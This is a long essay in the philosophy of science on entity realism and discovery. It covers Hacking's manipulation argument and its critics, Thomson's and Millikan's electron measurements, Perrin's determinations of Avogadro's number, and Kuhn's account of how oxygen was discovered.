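Taking a headache tablet usually fails the third condition. It delivers a drug, but it also makes people expect to feel better, and the expectation may relieve the pain by itself. Researchers therefore give a comparison group a placebo. Taking a tablet also fails the fourth condition if people tend to do it when a headache is at its worst and about to fade anyway. Assigning the tablets at random removes that correlation.

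A little algebra shows how misleading an impure manipulation can be. Suppose that Y = aX + bZ, where Z is some other cause of Y, and that the experimenter's action changes X by ΔX and Z by ΔZ. The effect is then

ΔY = aΔX + bΔZ

An experimenter who thinks that only X has changed will divide ΔY by ΔX and estimate the influence of X as a + bΔZ/ΔX. If a is zero, X has no effect on Y, but the experimenter will still conclude that it does.

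The users of PEGGY II had to worry about this because the difference they were looking for was so small. If reversing the polarisation had also slightly shifted the beam's energy or position, that shift might have changed the scattering by one part in ten thousand. They reversed the polarisation by switching the voltage on an optical cell. As a check, they also ran the experiment with a prism turned so that the electrons came out unpolarised while the voltage still switched. The difference disappeared, so the switching alone had not produced it.

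Woodward's conditions are harder to meet when nobody can observe X or knows exactly what it is. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever in a Vienna hospital by making doctors wash their hands after examining corpses. He thought the washing removed "cadaveric particles", but it also removed bacteria, which nobody yet connected with the disease. The fall in deaths was good evidence that something on the doctors' hands was killing the women, but because washing removed several things at once, the result didn't establish which one was responsible. Researchers who alter the internal activity of a neural network face the same difficulty.

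### How much theory manipulation needs

Alan Musgrave, a philosopher who defends realism about theories, objects that nobody can believe in an entity and believe nothing about it. Someone who claims to believe in hobgoblins, but has no idea what they do or what they are like, has told us nothing. Hacking answers that experimenters know a great deal about electrons, including their charge, mass and spin. These are the home truths, which he thinks physicists can hold without accepting any complete theory.

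Morrison replies that home truths usually come from theories. For example, the designers of PEGGY II relied on the electron's spin, and physicists' understanding of spin comes from quantum theory. Michela Massimi adds that the same experimental effect may fit several entities, so an experimenter has to choose between theories before saying which entity is producing it.

Hacking tried to make reference less dependent on theory by borrowing Putnam's causal account. On this account, "electron" refers to whatever causes certain effects, even if the speaker describes it wrongly. Thomson and Niels Bohr could therefore both talk about electrons although their theories were very different. Sankey thinks this makes reference too easy. If "phlogiston" meant only "whatever is responsible for burning", it could not have failed to refer, because something is responsible for burning. To explain why it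 did fail, we have to say that the word carried some description that nothing satisfied. An entity realist therefore needs some true descriptions of the entity as well as causal contact with it.

Sidzińska answers all these objections by reading Hacking as a pragmatist, a follower of John Dewey. Dewey rejected the idea that knowledge is a picture of the world and thought of it as something people show in successful action. On Sidzińska's reading, home truths are what experimenters take for granted to carry out a test, and they need not represent anything accurately. She also argues that the critics have shown only that some manipulations depend on theory, not that all do. Percy Spencer, for instance, was working on radar when a chocolate bar melted in his pocket, and he realised that microwaves could heat food.

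Sidzińska is right that a claim counts as a home truth because of its role in an experiment. Physicists can test a claim in one decade and rely on it to run experiments in the next. But dropping the requirement that home truths be true is a mistake if the aim is to say what someone has discovered. If "electrons are negatively charged" is only a useful rule, we cannot use it to identify the entity the experimenter has found. Sidzińska accepts that, on her reading, manipulation supports belief in some unspecified entity or entities. It seems better to say that home truths must be true, but that there are few of them and they can outlast the theory they came from. For instance, physicists kept the electron's charge and mass when they gave up Bohr's theory of the atom.

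### Holes in semiconductors

A more awkward objection is that people can apparently manipulate things that are not there. In a semiconductor, electrons fill almost all the available states in a certain range of energies, and a state with no electron in it is called a "hole". When a neighbouring electron moves into the hole, it leaves another behind, so the hole moves in the opposite direction, as an empty cinema seat moves along the row when people shuffle up. Physicists treat a hole as a particle with positive charge and positive mass. According to Nautilus' *An Arguably Unreal Particle Powers All of Your Electronics*, many semiconductors carry current mainly through holes.

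Holes are one of many kinds of quasi-particle, a pattern in the collective behaviour of a material that acts like a particle. Gelfert (2003) argues in *Manipulative success and the unreal* that quasi-particles pass Hacking's test but do not exist. Experimenters can set their spin and inject a current of them from one thin film into another, which is close to spraying them. Yet Gelfert thinks it follows from Hacking's own home truths that a solid consists only of atoms and electrons, not of quasi-particles as well.

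Ruyant doesn't see why electrons and holes can't both be real. Holes depend on electrons, but a thing can depend on something else and still be real. *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), a blog post that replies to Gelfert, borrows a comparison from the philosopher Brigitte Falkenburg: quasi-particles are as real as the value of a share on the stock exchange. A share price is nothing more than what traders do, but it still has effects and can ruin someone financially.

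Sidzińska replies more generally that a fiction has no causal powers, so if a manipulation produced an effect, the experimenters must have been manipulating something real, even if they described it badly. She applies this to two examples from the philosopher Hasok Chang. Georg Stahl, an early advocate of phlogiston, transformed substances by what he thought was adding or removing phlogiston. Count Rumford used mirrors and cones to direct "frigorific rays", which he believed carried cold.

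These cases should not all be judged the same way. The description of a hole is accurate but incomplete, and physicists can say which arrangement of electrons it describes. Rumford's description was wrong. A thermometer facing a cold object cools because it radiates more heat than it receives, not because anything carries cold towards it. Sidzińska is right that Rumford was controlling something, namely thermal radiation, but he had not discovered rays of cold. He could not have learned this from his success with the mirrors, because both accounts predict that the thermometer will cool.

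### Stars, black holes and gravitational lenses

Nobody can experiment on a distant galaxy. In 1989 Hacking applied his view to gravitational lenses, massive objects that bend light from a source behind them, so that astronomers may see several images of it. He concluded that the most that astronomers can claim about such things is van Fraassen's empirical adequacy. Morrison took conclusions like this as a reason to doubt Hacking's criterion, since most people think stars are real. Shapere, whose definition of direct observation covers the centre of the Sun, replied to Hacking in 1993 that gravitational lenses have observable effects on light and that this is reason enough to believe in them.

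Sidzińska defends Hacking by saying that manipulation is a sufficient condition for an entity's reality but not a necessary one. On this reading, his argument implies nothing about whether galaxies are real. She regards this as an advantage, because scientists have often been wrong about what seemed obviously real. But it also means that Hacking's scepticism about gravitational lenses does not follow from his argument about electrons. To support that scepticism, he needs the further claim that only manipulation can justify belief in an unobservable entity.

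That claim is hard to accept. The physicists at LIGO cannot move a black hole, but they calibrated their detector by manipulating its mirrors, and its data gave them good reason to believe in the black holes it detected. Woodward's conditions also do not require a person to carry out the intervention. For example, when one star drifts in front of another, its gravity makes the more distant star appear to brighten and then fade. The nearer star's motion changes the alignment without affecting the distant star, as an experimenter would try to do.

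Manipulation was not necessary to justify belief in electrons either. *Are There Really Electrons?* accepts that manipulation often gives grounds for belief, but objects that PEGGY II came far too late to be the reason for believing in electrons, because physicists already had good evidence for them early in the twentieth century. Hacking could reasonably answer that he was describing the strongest evidence, not the earliest, but that answer gives up any claim that physicists had to manipulate electrons before they were entitled to believe in them.

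The set of things people can manipulate also changes. Miller lists neutrinos among the entities that Hacking's realism leaves out. Yet the Gargamelle group had found evidence of neutral currents in the 1970s by firing a beam of neutrinos into its detector, which looks very much like using neutrinos as a tool. If existence depended on manipulation, neutrinos would have become real when someone learned to make a beam of them. It makes more sense to say that the evidence for them improved.

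### What "exists" has to mean

Ruyant thinks that entity realists should respond to quasi-particles by changing what they mean by existence. He begins with Hacking's remark that we are sure of ordinary objects because of what we do with them and what they do to us. This continuity with everyday life is much of what makes entity realism attractive. But many metaphysicians deny that ordinary objects exist. If someone removes atoms from a table one at a time, there will eventually be no table, but no single atom's removal makes the difference. Some metaphysicians conclude that there are only atoms arranged in the shape of a table.

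By that standard, a table has no stronger claim to be real than a hole in a semiconductor. An entity realist could deny that either is real, but would then have to explain why manipulation is a reliable guide to the existence of electrons when it misleads us about nearly all everyday objects.

The entity realist might say instead that tables belong to a real kind, whose boundaries do not depend on what people think, but Ruyant doubts that this works. According to Amie Thomasson, something is a chair if it results from a largely successful attempt to make a chair. What counts as a chair then depends on its makers' intentions, and they cannot all be wrong about what a chair is. On a rival theory, the kind depends on the function for which people have copied earlier examples, so the makers can be mistaken. But such a function depends on the object's surroundings, not on what it is made of. The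 same is true of some scientific kinds, since a molecule that is a gene in one organism may not be one in another.

Ruyant proposes dropping the requirement that real things belong to kinds independent of minds. Money exists in the ordinary sense, although it would not exist without people, and a forged banknote is still not real money. If entity realists use "exists" in this deflated sense, they can accept tables, holes and electrons without claiming that any of these categories marks a natural boundary. Ruyant admits that some philosophers may not want to call the result realism, but he suspects the dispute would be about a word.

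His proposal fits Hacking's argument well, because spraying a ball with electrons shows little about whether "electron" is a natural kind. But he may concede more than he needs to. Even if people decide how to classify something, whether a thing with certain causal powers is present can be independent of anyone's mind. The users of PEGGY II, for example, did not decide how many electrons scattered. The deflated sense also does not make every successful manipulation a discovery, since rays of cold, like forged money, are still not what people took them for.

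### Sufficient, necessary or neither

Suárez distinguishes two claims that an entity realist might make. One is that if someone can manipulate an entity, it is real. This is true but not much help, because "manipulate", like "discover", is a success word. Nobody can manipulate phlogiston, even if they are sure they are doing it. The other claim is that we have a special kind of warrant for believing in an entity if and only if we believe that we are manipulating it. This condition is too easy to meet, since Priestley and Rumford both believed they were manipulating entities that turned out not to exist.

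An experimenter needs good evidence that the manipulation is working as intended. The apparatus should depend on specific properties of the entity, and the experimenter should have reason to think that the effect comes from those properties and is not a side effect of the procedure. Being able to produce the same change in different ways also helps. PEGGY II did well by these standards. With such evidence, manipulation is enough to justify the claim that something with the relevant properties exists, but not everything else the experimenter believes about it. Manipulation is also not necessary, because people can have excellent evidence for things they will never manipulate.

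Some recent work adds further tests. *Making the unreal real* reports that philosophers have supplemented manipulation with properties such as observability and countability, and Ruey-Lin Chen has argued that experimenters can pick out individual entities by manipulating them. Ruyant suggests that it matters whether experimenters can control the presence of an entity and not only its effects. He cites Ann-Sophie Barwich and Karim Bschir's history of G-protein coupled receptors, proteins in the cell membrane through which many drugs act. Pharmacologists classified drugs by their effects on supposed receptors for decades before anyone could isolate one. The drugs worked throughout that time, but doubting that a receptor was a definite thing became much harder once biochemists could put one into a cell that lacked it and see the cell begin to respond.

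## Measuring a property: the case of the electron

Franklin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that experimenting on an entity and measuring its properties can justify belief in it, as manipulation can, even if nobody yet uses it as a tool. He calls his position "conjectural" realism, because people with good reasons to believe in an entity can still be wrong, as many were about phlogiston.

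It isn't obvious why measuring a property should help establish that an entity exists. Blondlot measured the positions of N-rays in a spectrum, even though N-rays don't exist. A measured value is evidence for an entity only if there is reason to think that the value would have been different, or would never have stabilized, without the entity. Franklin's main example is J. J. Thomson's work on the electron, in which the measurements were rather inaccurate.

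### Cathode rays

If someone pumps most of the air out of a glass tube and applies a high voltage between two electrodes inside it, the glass glows green near the cathode, the negative electrode. The German physicist Julius Plücker described this glow in the late 1850s. In 1869 his former student Johann Hittorf put a solid object in front of the cathode and saw its shadow on the glass, so something was travelling from the cathode in straight lines. Physicists came to call it cathode rays.

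British physicists mostly thought that cathode rays were streams of negatively charged particles, while German physicists thought they were some process in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Magnets bent the rays into a circle, as they would bend the path of a charged particle, but Heinrich Hertz found no sign that the rays carried charge or that an electric field deflected them. In 1894 his protégé Philipp Lenard reported that they seemed to pass straight through thin aluminium foil.

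The French physicist Jean Perrin then caught the rays in a metal cylinder and found that it became negatively charged. Supporters of the ether theory could accept this result. They agreed that the cathode shot off charged particles, but said that these had no more to do with the rays than a bullet has to do with the flash of the rifle.

Thomson's article *Cathode Rays* (October 1897) describes a version of Perrin's experiment that answers this objection. He put the cylinder to one side, out of the path of the rays, and steered them with a magnet. The negative charge followed the rays, since the cylinder collected a lot of it when they reached its slit and very little when they fell short or overshot.

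Thomson also deflected the rays with an electric field, which Hertz had failed to do, by pumping more of the conducting gas out of the tube. In a good vacuum, two volts between a pair of metal plates was enough to move the glowing patch at the end of the tube. In a slightly worse vacuum, the patch moved and then crept back. This is what should happen if charged particles in the gas slowly collect on the plates and cancel the field, so Thomson could watch the artefact that had misled Hertz develop.

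### The mass-to-charge ratio

Thomson concluded that the rays were charged particles of matter and asked what kind of particles they were. He could not weigh a single particle, but he could calculate the ratio of its mass m to its charge e from how the beam bent.

Suppose that a particle travels at speed v between two plates of length l. It takes a time l/v to pass them. An electric field F pushes it sideways with a force Fe, so it leaves with a sideways speed of (Fe/m)(l/v). Dividing this by v gives the angle of deflection, provided that the angle is small:

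θ = Fel/(mv²)

A magnetic field H exerts a force Hev instead, which deflects the beam by

φ = Hel/(mv)

Thomson adjusted the magnetic field until the two deflections were equal. The forces are then equal too, so Fe = Hev and

v = F/H

Putting this into the equation for θ gives

m/e = H²l/(Fθ)

In one trial with air in the tube, θ was 6/110 of a radian, or about 3 degrees. The plates were 5 cm long, H was 5 and F was 1.8 × 10¹⁰ in the units Thomson used. The speed was therefore 3.6 × 10⁹ cm per second, about 12% of the speed of light, and the ratio was

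m/e = (5² × 5)/(1.8 × 10¹⁰ × 6/110) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷

grams per unit of charge, where one unit is 10 coulombs. Seven trials gave values from 1.1 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

His other method used heat. He let the rays strike a small metal junction inside a cylinder, and measured the charge Q that they delivered and the rise in the junction's temperature, which gave their energy W. If N particles arrive, then Q = Ne and W = ½Nmv². The curve of the beam in a magnetic field gives a third quantity, I = mv/e. Combining the three gives

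m/e = I²Q/(2W)

The heat method gave values of the ratio from about 0.3 to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, depending mainly on which of three tubes Thomson used. Within a tube, the gas made hardly any difference. The averages in the first tube were 0.40 for air, 0.42 for hydrogen and 0.40 for carbon dioxide, all times 10⁻⁷. Changing the electrode metal made no difference.

Before the electron, the smallest mass-to-charge ratio (m/e) anyone had measured was that of the hydrogen ion, the charged form of hydrogen that carries current through a solution. Its m/e is about 10⁻⁴, roughly a thousand times larger than the electron's.

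### What the ratio showed

Smith (1997), in *J. J. Thomson and The Electron*, points out that these measurements are not impressive. The results vary by more than a factor of four, and the ranges from the two methods don't overlap. The modern value is 0.57 × 10⁻⁷. One of Thomson's heat trials gave exactly this value, but he thought the results from that tube were too low because charge had leaked from the cylinder.

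When Thomson deflected the glowing patch, it spread into bright and dark bands, which suggested that the particles did not all have the same ratio. He took his readings from the brightest band, or from the middle if no band stood out. About a year later an undergraduate, R. J. Strutt, traced the bands to the induction coil that powered the tube. Its voltage fluctuated, so the particles left the cathode at different speeds.

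An error of a factor of three or four could not explain the thousandfold difference from hydrogen, so whatever carried the charge in cathode rays was not an ion of any known kind.

The ratio m/e could be small because m was small or because e was large, and Thomson thought both were true. He had some separate evidence that the carriers were small, since Lenard's rays travelled about half a centimetre through air, whereas a molecule travels about a hundred-thousandth of a centimetre before it hits another. But according to Smith, the 1897 experiments had not shown that every particle in the rays had the same ratio, or that the particles were parts of atoms. The Irish physicist George Fitzgerald proposed that they were free charges in the ether, whose apparent mass came entirely from their electric and magnetic fields.

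Thomson also did not rule out that the rays were waves. Their speed varied with the voltage and was always well below that of light, which ruled out only electromagnetic waves. To rule out waves of every kind, he would have needed to assume that nothing made of particles can also behave as a wave.

Other physicists obtained similar ratios and drew different conclusions. Walter Kaufmann got a value within about 6% of the modern one. He also found that changing the gas or the electrodes did not change the ratio, and he concluded that the hypothesis of charged particles shot from the cathode was insufficient. Emil Wiechert had announced a particle thousands of times lighter than hydrogen in January 1897, but he had assumed its charge rather than measured it. Thomson's value was less accurate than Kaufmann's, but he used two methods and was the only one to propose immediately that the particles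 came from inside atoms. His son George, also a physicist, wrote in *The septuagenarian electron* (1967) that the main ideas of 1897 had strong evidence, "though a little short of proof".

### Measuring the charge

To find out whether the mass m was small, someone had to measure the charge e separately. In 1899 Thomson admitted he had not seen how to do this for cathode rays. He turned instead to a metal plate that gives off negative charge under ultraviolet light, because there he could adapt a method he had used the year before on gases exposed to X-rays.

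The method depended on counting ions. If n ions in each cubic centimetre drift at an average speed u, the current through each square centimetre is neu. Ernest Rutherford, then one of Thomson's research students, had already measured u. To find n, Thomson made the damp gas expand suddenly, so that a droplet of water formed around each ion. He then watched how fast the cloud fell. A small droplet of radius a falls through air at a steady speed

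s = 2gρa²/(9η)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of water and η is the viscosity of air. So the speed gives the radius, the radius gives the mass of a droplet, and dividing the total mass of water by this gives the number of droplets.

The charge came to about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs with X-rays and slightly more with ultraviolet light. This was about 35% too high, but close to the charge physicists then attributed to the hydrogen ion. Thomson also measured m/e for the charge given off by the illuminated plate and by a hot carbon filament, and reported that both ratios were the same as for cathode rays. If e was the same as the hydrogen ion's charge, m had to be tiny, and he put it at about 1/700 of the hydrogen ion's mass. The modern figure is about 1/1,836.

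Thomson had still not measured the charge of anything in a cathode ray. He inferred the charge from the principle that two things with the same distinctive value of a property are probably the same kind of thing. Smith thinks this gave physicists compelling grounds to accept the conclusion provisionally and build on it. He also reports that the claim that the particles were smaller than atoms began to gain acceptance only after the 1899 paper.

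Another gap was that a cloud of droplets gives only an average charge per ion. Robert Millikan, an American physicist, closed it by watching single drops of oil rise and fall in an electric field. *Are There Really Electrons?* reports that he saw between one and two thousand changes in the charge on his drops, and that every change was a small whole-number multiple of the same amount. He left out some of his data without saying so, but including all the good data would change his value for e by only about one part in a thousand.

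### Why agreement between methods matters

Millikan's final value for the electron's charge was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with a stated error of 0.003 × 10⁻¹⁹. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, so he was wrong by more than three times his stated error, mainly because he used an inaccurate figure for the viscosity of air. Measuring more drops would not have revealed the mistake, because he used the same figure for every drop.

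A measurement that does not depend on the viscosity of air can expose such an error. Suppose each of two methods has a 20% chance of a serious fault, the faults are unrelated, and a faulty method is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. The chance that both methods are right is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The chance that both are wrong but agree is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.004. If they agree, the chance that their answer is wrong is therefore 0.004/0.644, or about 0.6%. Repeating one method more precisely would leave its chance of a serious fault at 20%.

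Results from different methods need to agree only as closely as the conclusion requires. To decide whether cathode rays were ordinary ions, Thomson needed the right power of ten for their mass-to-charge ratio, and his methods agreed that closely. They did not agree closely enough to decide between 0.5 and 0.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Perrin, who had caught cathode rays in his cylinder, later used the same kind of reasoning to argue that molecules exist. He measured Avogadro's number, which is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance called a mole. In one experiment he mixed tiny grains of resin into water and counted them through a microscope at different heights. Gravity pulls the grains down and collisions with molecules scatter them, so they thin out with height as the air does in the atmosphere. If there are n₀ grains in a given volume at the bottom and n at height h, then

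N = RT ln(n₀/n)/(wh)

where N is Avogadro's number, w is the weight of a grain in water, T is the temperature and R is a constant known from the behaviour of gases.

Perrin also obtained Avogadro's number by measuring how far single grains wandered in a given time. Other methods used the blue of the sky, or the volume of helium formed from a counted number of alpha particles from radium. By 1913 Perrin could list about a dozen determinations, all between roughly 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. If molecules did not exist, there would be no reason for the colour of the sky and the settling of resin to give about the same number.

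The charge of the electron provides another way to calculate Avogadro's number. Releasing a mole of hydrogen atoms from a solution takes about 96,500 coulombs, and dividing this by Millikan's value for the electron's charge gives 6.06 × 10²³.

Selective comparison can easily exaggerate agreement of this kind. Thomson checked his 1898 value for the charge by using it to calculate the number of molecules in a cubic centimetre of gas. He got 20 × 10¹⁸ and noted that experiments on the viscosity of air gave 21 × 10¹⁸. Smith observes that a prominent 1899 textbook gave 60 × 10¹⁸. Perrin's case is stronger partly because he compared so many results.

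### Chen and Hricko's criterion

Some philosophers want more than a measured value. Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental Individuation and Philosophical Retail Arguments*, say that we should believe in an entity when scientists have produced an individual instance or sample of it. To do this, experimenters must separate the instance from its surroundings, keep it in one piece, and use it to investigate something else. The third condition is Hacking's, and Chen and Hricko add the other two because experimenters can also manipulate a mere effect of their apparatus, which does not survive on its own.

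Humphry Davy's work on potassium meets all three conditions. In 1807 he passed an electric current through moist potash and saw small metallic globules appear. He got the same result in a vacuum, and with copper, silver and gold in place of his platinum instruments, so the globules did not come from the air or the instruments. They soon tarnished or exploded, but he found he could preserve them in naphtha, an oily liquid. The next year he used potassium to extract oxygen from boracic acid, which nobody had managed to break down.

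The muriatic radical fails the test. Antoine Lavoisier believed that every acid contains oxygen, so he held that muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, consisted of oxygen and an unknown substance, the radical. Chemists tried for years to isolate the radical, but in 1810 Davy argued that it did not exist. Whenever an experiment seemed to release oxygen from the related gas now called chlorine, water had been present and could have supplied it. The acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. Chen and Hricko conclude that the repeated failure to produce a sample is sufficient reason to reject the radical.

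This gives the failures too much weight. Chemists also failed for decades to isolate fluorine, until Henri Moissan succeeded in 1886. The muriatic radical is different because Davy could explain what muriatic acid was without it. Chen and Hricko partly recognise this, since they say that his explanation is what stops anyone from blaming the failures on poor equipment.

Their verdict on Thomson is "indefinite". He separated cathode rays from other currents and steered them, so he individuated the rays, but he never isolated a single particle. They also object that his measurement of the mass-to-charge ratio (m/e) assumed particles from the start. A continuous charged substance might also have such a ratio, so measuring it doesn't show that the rays consist of particles, just as measuring the mass of a litre of water doesn't show that water consists of molecules.

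They are right about the conclusion but not quite right about the assumption. In the heat method, N cancels out, so the result is the same if Q is the total charge of a continuous substance and W its total energy. The measured ratio did not depend on the particle hypothesis and therefore could not confirm that the rays consisted of separate particles. Millikan's finding that electric charges were whole-number multiples of a single unit was much better evidence for separate particles, and he reached it by measurement, without isolating an electron.

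Chen and Hricko do not claim their criterion is the only one. They allow that the various measurements of Avogadro's number were a good reason to believe in atoms, which nobody at the time could isolate. They therefore disagree with Franklin mostly about how much Thomson had shown by 1897, not about whether measurement can ever be enough.

Chen and Hricko think that the criterion was appropriate for electrons in 1897 but may not be today, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible in theory to isolate an electron. Physicists have held a single electron in a trap for months, though it is debatable whether that fully individuates it. Either way, we have to know roughly what kind of thing an electron is before we can tell whether the criterion applies to it. This makes the criterion less independent of theory than Chen and Hricko want it to be.

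### What later theories kept

In 1923 Louis de Broglie proposed that electrons are waves, and experimenters soon confirmed that beams of them spread and interfere as waves do. J. J. Thomson's son George shared a Nobel Prize for this work. The philosophers of physics Jonathan Bain and John Norton argue that this reversal should not make us give up the idea that J. J. Thomson discovered a particle. On their account, successive theories of the electron have kept a core of stable properties and added to it, and the later theories can explain why the earlier ones worked as well as they did.

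Smith's analysis of the 1897 experiments supports them. When physicists established the wave behaviour of electrons, they did not have to correct Thomson's measurements, because his equations had not excluded it. Franklin makes a similar point about the theories from Maxwell's electromagnetism to the present. Physicists now know the charge and mass of the electron far more precisely, but they are still measuring the same two quantities. Arabatzis, in *Representing Electrons*, also holds that changes in how physicists have represented the electron do not undermine its identity or existence.

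Niels Bohr's picture of electrons orbiting inside the atom did not last, although a calculation based on it closely matched observation. In 1913 he calculated a constant that fixes the colours of light that hydrogen emits, using only the electron's mass, its charge and Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Millikan later repeated the calculation with better figures and got 3.294 × 10¹⁵ per second, while the observed value was 3.290 × 10¹⁵. Millikan took this as an extraordinary justification of Bohr's claim that electrons travel in orbits, and challenged critics to get the equation in some other way. Erwin Schrödinger soon did so with a theory that has no such orbits. The agreement had confirmed the values of the mass and charge, but not Bohr's picture of what electrons do inside an atom.

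A critic could object that this relies on hindsight, because if we call whatever survived "the core", the core is bound to have survived. The philosopher Kyle Stanford requires a criterion that people could have applied at the time. Measurement meets this requirement fairly well. In 1899 a careful reader could have separated the mass-to-charge ratio, which Thomson had found in three phenomena, from his conjecture that atoms contain nothing but corpuscles, as he called the particles. He had no comparable measurements to support the conjecture, and by 1906 his own estimates of the number of corpuscles in an atom implied that nearly all of its mass came from something else.

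Even the measured properties needed some correction. Thomson described the mass of his particle as invariable. In 1901 and 1902 Kaufmann measured the much faster particles that radium emits, and he got a consistent ratio only by allowing for an increase in mass with speed.

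## Understanding what was found: Kuhn's requirement

J. J. Thomson was wrong about many things, but he was right about enough of the electron's properties for people to call him its discoverer. Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a discoverer always has to be right about something. Discovery requires someone to recognise what a new thing is, not just produce it in the laboratory. Kuhn's main example is oxygen.

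### Three chemists and one gas

In the early 1770s most chemists still believed that burning things release phlogiston into the air, but the theory already had difficulties. According to NYU's lecture slides *Kuhn*, some metals gain weight when they burn, and in a closed vessel the air loses exactly as much weight as the metal gains. This suggests that burning takes something out of the air instead of adding something to it.

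Scheele was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample of oxygen. Kuhn leaves him out of the argument because Scheele published only after others had announced the gas, and so did not influence what happened next.

In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the red oxide of mercury and collected the gas it released. At first he took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. After further tests in 1775, he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual, or "dephlogisticated air". This explained why things burned so well in it, since air with little phlogiston could absorb more.

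Antoine Lavoisier began similar experiments after Priestley, possibly because Priestley had given him a hint. Early in 1775 he reported that the gas was "air itself entire without alteration", only purer and easier to breathe. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Priestley never accepted this. But Lavoisier was also mistaken, because he thought oxygen was a "principle of acidity" and became a gas only by combining with caloric, a substance of heat that does not exist.

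Kuhn then tries to date the discovery. In 1774 Priestley thought he had a familiar gas, and in 1775 neither man thought he had a new substance. The year 1777 is more plausible, but Lavoisier still held his false beliefs about acidity and caloric. Chemists gave up the principle of acidity only after 1810 and caloric only in the 1860s, and by then they had long treated oxygen as a standard chemical substance. Kuhn says only that the discovery took place between 1774 and 1777 "or shortly thereafter". He thinks any exact date would be arbitrary, because recognising what something is takes time when nobody has the right concept ready.

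Kuhn has another, weaker argument against Priestley. Priestley's sample was impure, and if holding impure oxygen counted as discovering it, everyone who ever bottled air would have discovered it. But someone who bottles air cannot tell the oxygen in it from the nitrogen, whereas Priestley noticed that his gas behaved differently from air. Schindler adds in *Scientific Discovery* that a purer sample would not have helped Priestley, since he would still have misunderstood what it was.

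Kuhn's real objection is that Priestley's conception was false. He remarks that if we still believed in dephlogisticated air, we would not hesitate to call Priestley its discoverer. Schindler points out that Kuhn's argument requires a discoverer's conception to be correct, although Kuhn never states this requirement.

### How expectations hide a new thing

Priestley and Lavoisier were slow to recognise oxygen partly because of how they tested it. Nitric oxide combines with oxygen to form nitrogen dioxide, which dissolves in water:

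2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂

Chemists used this reaction to measure the "goodness" of air. They mixed two volumes of air with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured how much gas remained. When Priestley and Lavoisier did this with the new gas, the remainder was close to what they expected from ordinary air, so they identified it as ordinary air.

According to the equation, two volumes of oxygen can use up four volumes of nitric oxide, so a single volume of nitric oxide ran out and left most of the oxygen behind. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost no gas remained. Kuhn concludes that by relying on the standard test, chemists had committed themselves to the view that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

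The example only partly supports Kuhn's claim that observation depends on expectations. Priestley found the anomalous result while he still believed in phlogiston. He needed a different measurement, not Lavoisier's theory, to notice it.

Kuhn also compares science to a psychological experiment from 1949. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to 28 people. Some of the cards had the wrong colour, such as a black heart. People needed about 114 milliseconds to identify these cards, compared with 28 milliseconds for normal ones, and all but one person mistook at least some of them for normal cards. This is only an analogy, because scientists can look at their results for as long as they like.

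A better illustration comes from nuclear physics. In the 1930s, physicists and chemists who bombarded uranium with neutrons expected to produce elements close to uranium, and mostly tested for those. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found what seemed to be barium, an element with a little over half uranium's mass. They wrote in 1939 that as chemists they ought to call it barium, but that as "nuclear chemists" they could not bring themselves to contradict all previous experience in nuclear physics. Lise Meitner's theoretical work was crucial to recognising that the uranium nucleus had split.

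Understanding need not take years. On 8 November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was working with cathode rays when he noticed a screen glowing some distance from his shielded tube. Over the next seven weeks he found that whatever caused the glow travelled in straight lines, cast shadows and did not bend in a magnetic field. At least one other investigator had already seen such a glow without recognising its significance. Kuhn therefore dates the discovery of X-rays to the period between 8 November and 28 December.

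Röntgen understood little about X-rays. He was convinced that they were not cathode rays and were in some way like light, but physicists did not establish that they were electromagnetic waves until 1912. If he discovered X-rays in 1895, as Kuhn says, then discovering something can require little more understanding than the ability to tell it from familiar things.

### Observed first or predicted first

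In a *Science* article also published in 1962, Kuhn distinguished two types of discovery. Oxygen and X-rays belong to the type in which scientists observe something unexpected and work out afterwards what it is. In the other type, they have a correct conception of the entity before they observe it. His examples are the neutrino, radio waves and the chemical elements that Dmitri Mendeleev predicted from gaps in his periodic table. Schindler calls the two types "that-what" and "what-that" discoveries, after the order in which the discovery-that and the discovery-what occur.

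Kuhn also thought that when scientists have predicted something, they know what they are looking for, so finding it can complete the discovery at once. Success is then "an occasion only for congratulations, not for surprise". When they have not predicted it, he thought, they go through a period of uncertainty, and historians often cannot attribute the discovery to one person.

Whether a discovery happens in an instant depends on when one starts counting. The discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, took almost fifty years if one counts from the prediction. Schindler defends Kuhn's choice to start from the observation, because until then there is only an unconfirmed prediction. However, he thinks Kuhn was too optimistic in expecting few disputes over priority when scientists find what they predicted, since several groups claimed to have predicted the Higgs boson. He also sees no difficulty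 in naming the discoverers when the observation comes first. Priestley discovered that oxygen exists and Lavoisier discovered what it is, even if neither did both.

A theory can also lead to a discovery without being correct. In the eighteenth century, experimenters who thought electricity was a fluid tried to collect it in glass vessels of water. The result was the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Schindler does not count this as a predicted discovery, because the theory helped people find the effect but gave a false account of it.

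Kuhn associated unexpected discoveries with changes of paradigm, meaning the theories, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. He also held that rival paradigms are "incommensurable", roughly that scientists have no neutral standard for comparing them. But if there is no neutral standard for comparing the phlogiston theory with Lavoisier's theory, it is hard to see how Kuhn can say that Priestley's conception was incorrect. Schindler keeps the two types of discovery and the requirement of correctness, but gives up incommensurability.

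### How correct the conception must be

Kuhn's main omission is not saying how correct a discoverer's conception of the entity has to be. Requiring it to be entirely correct would mean that nobody discovered oxygen until the 1860s at the earliest. But if any true belief about the entity were enough, Priestley would qualify as having discovered oxygen.

Schindler proposed in *Scientific Discovery* that to discover X, someone must observe X or its direct effects and correctly identify enough of its essential properties to tell it apart from other things at that time. The discoverer does not have to know all of these properties.

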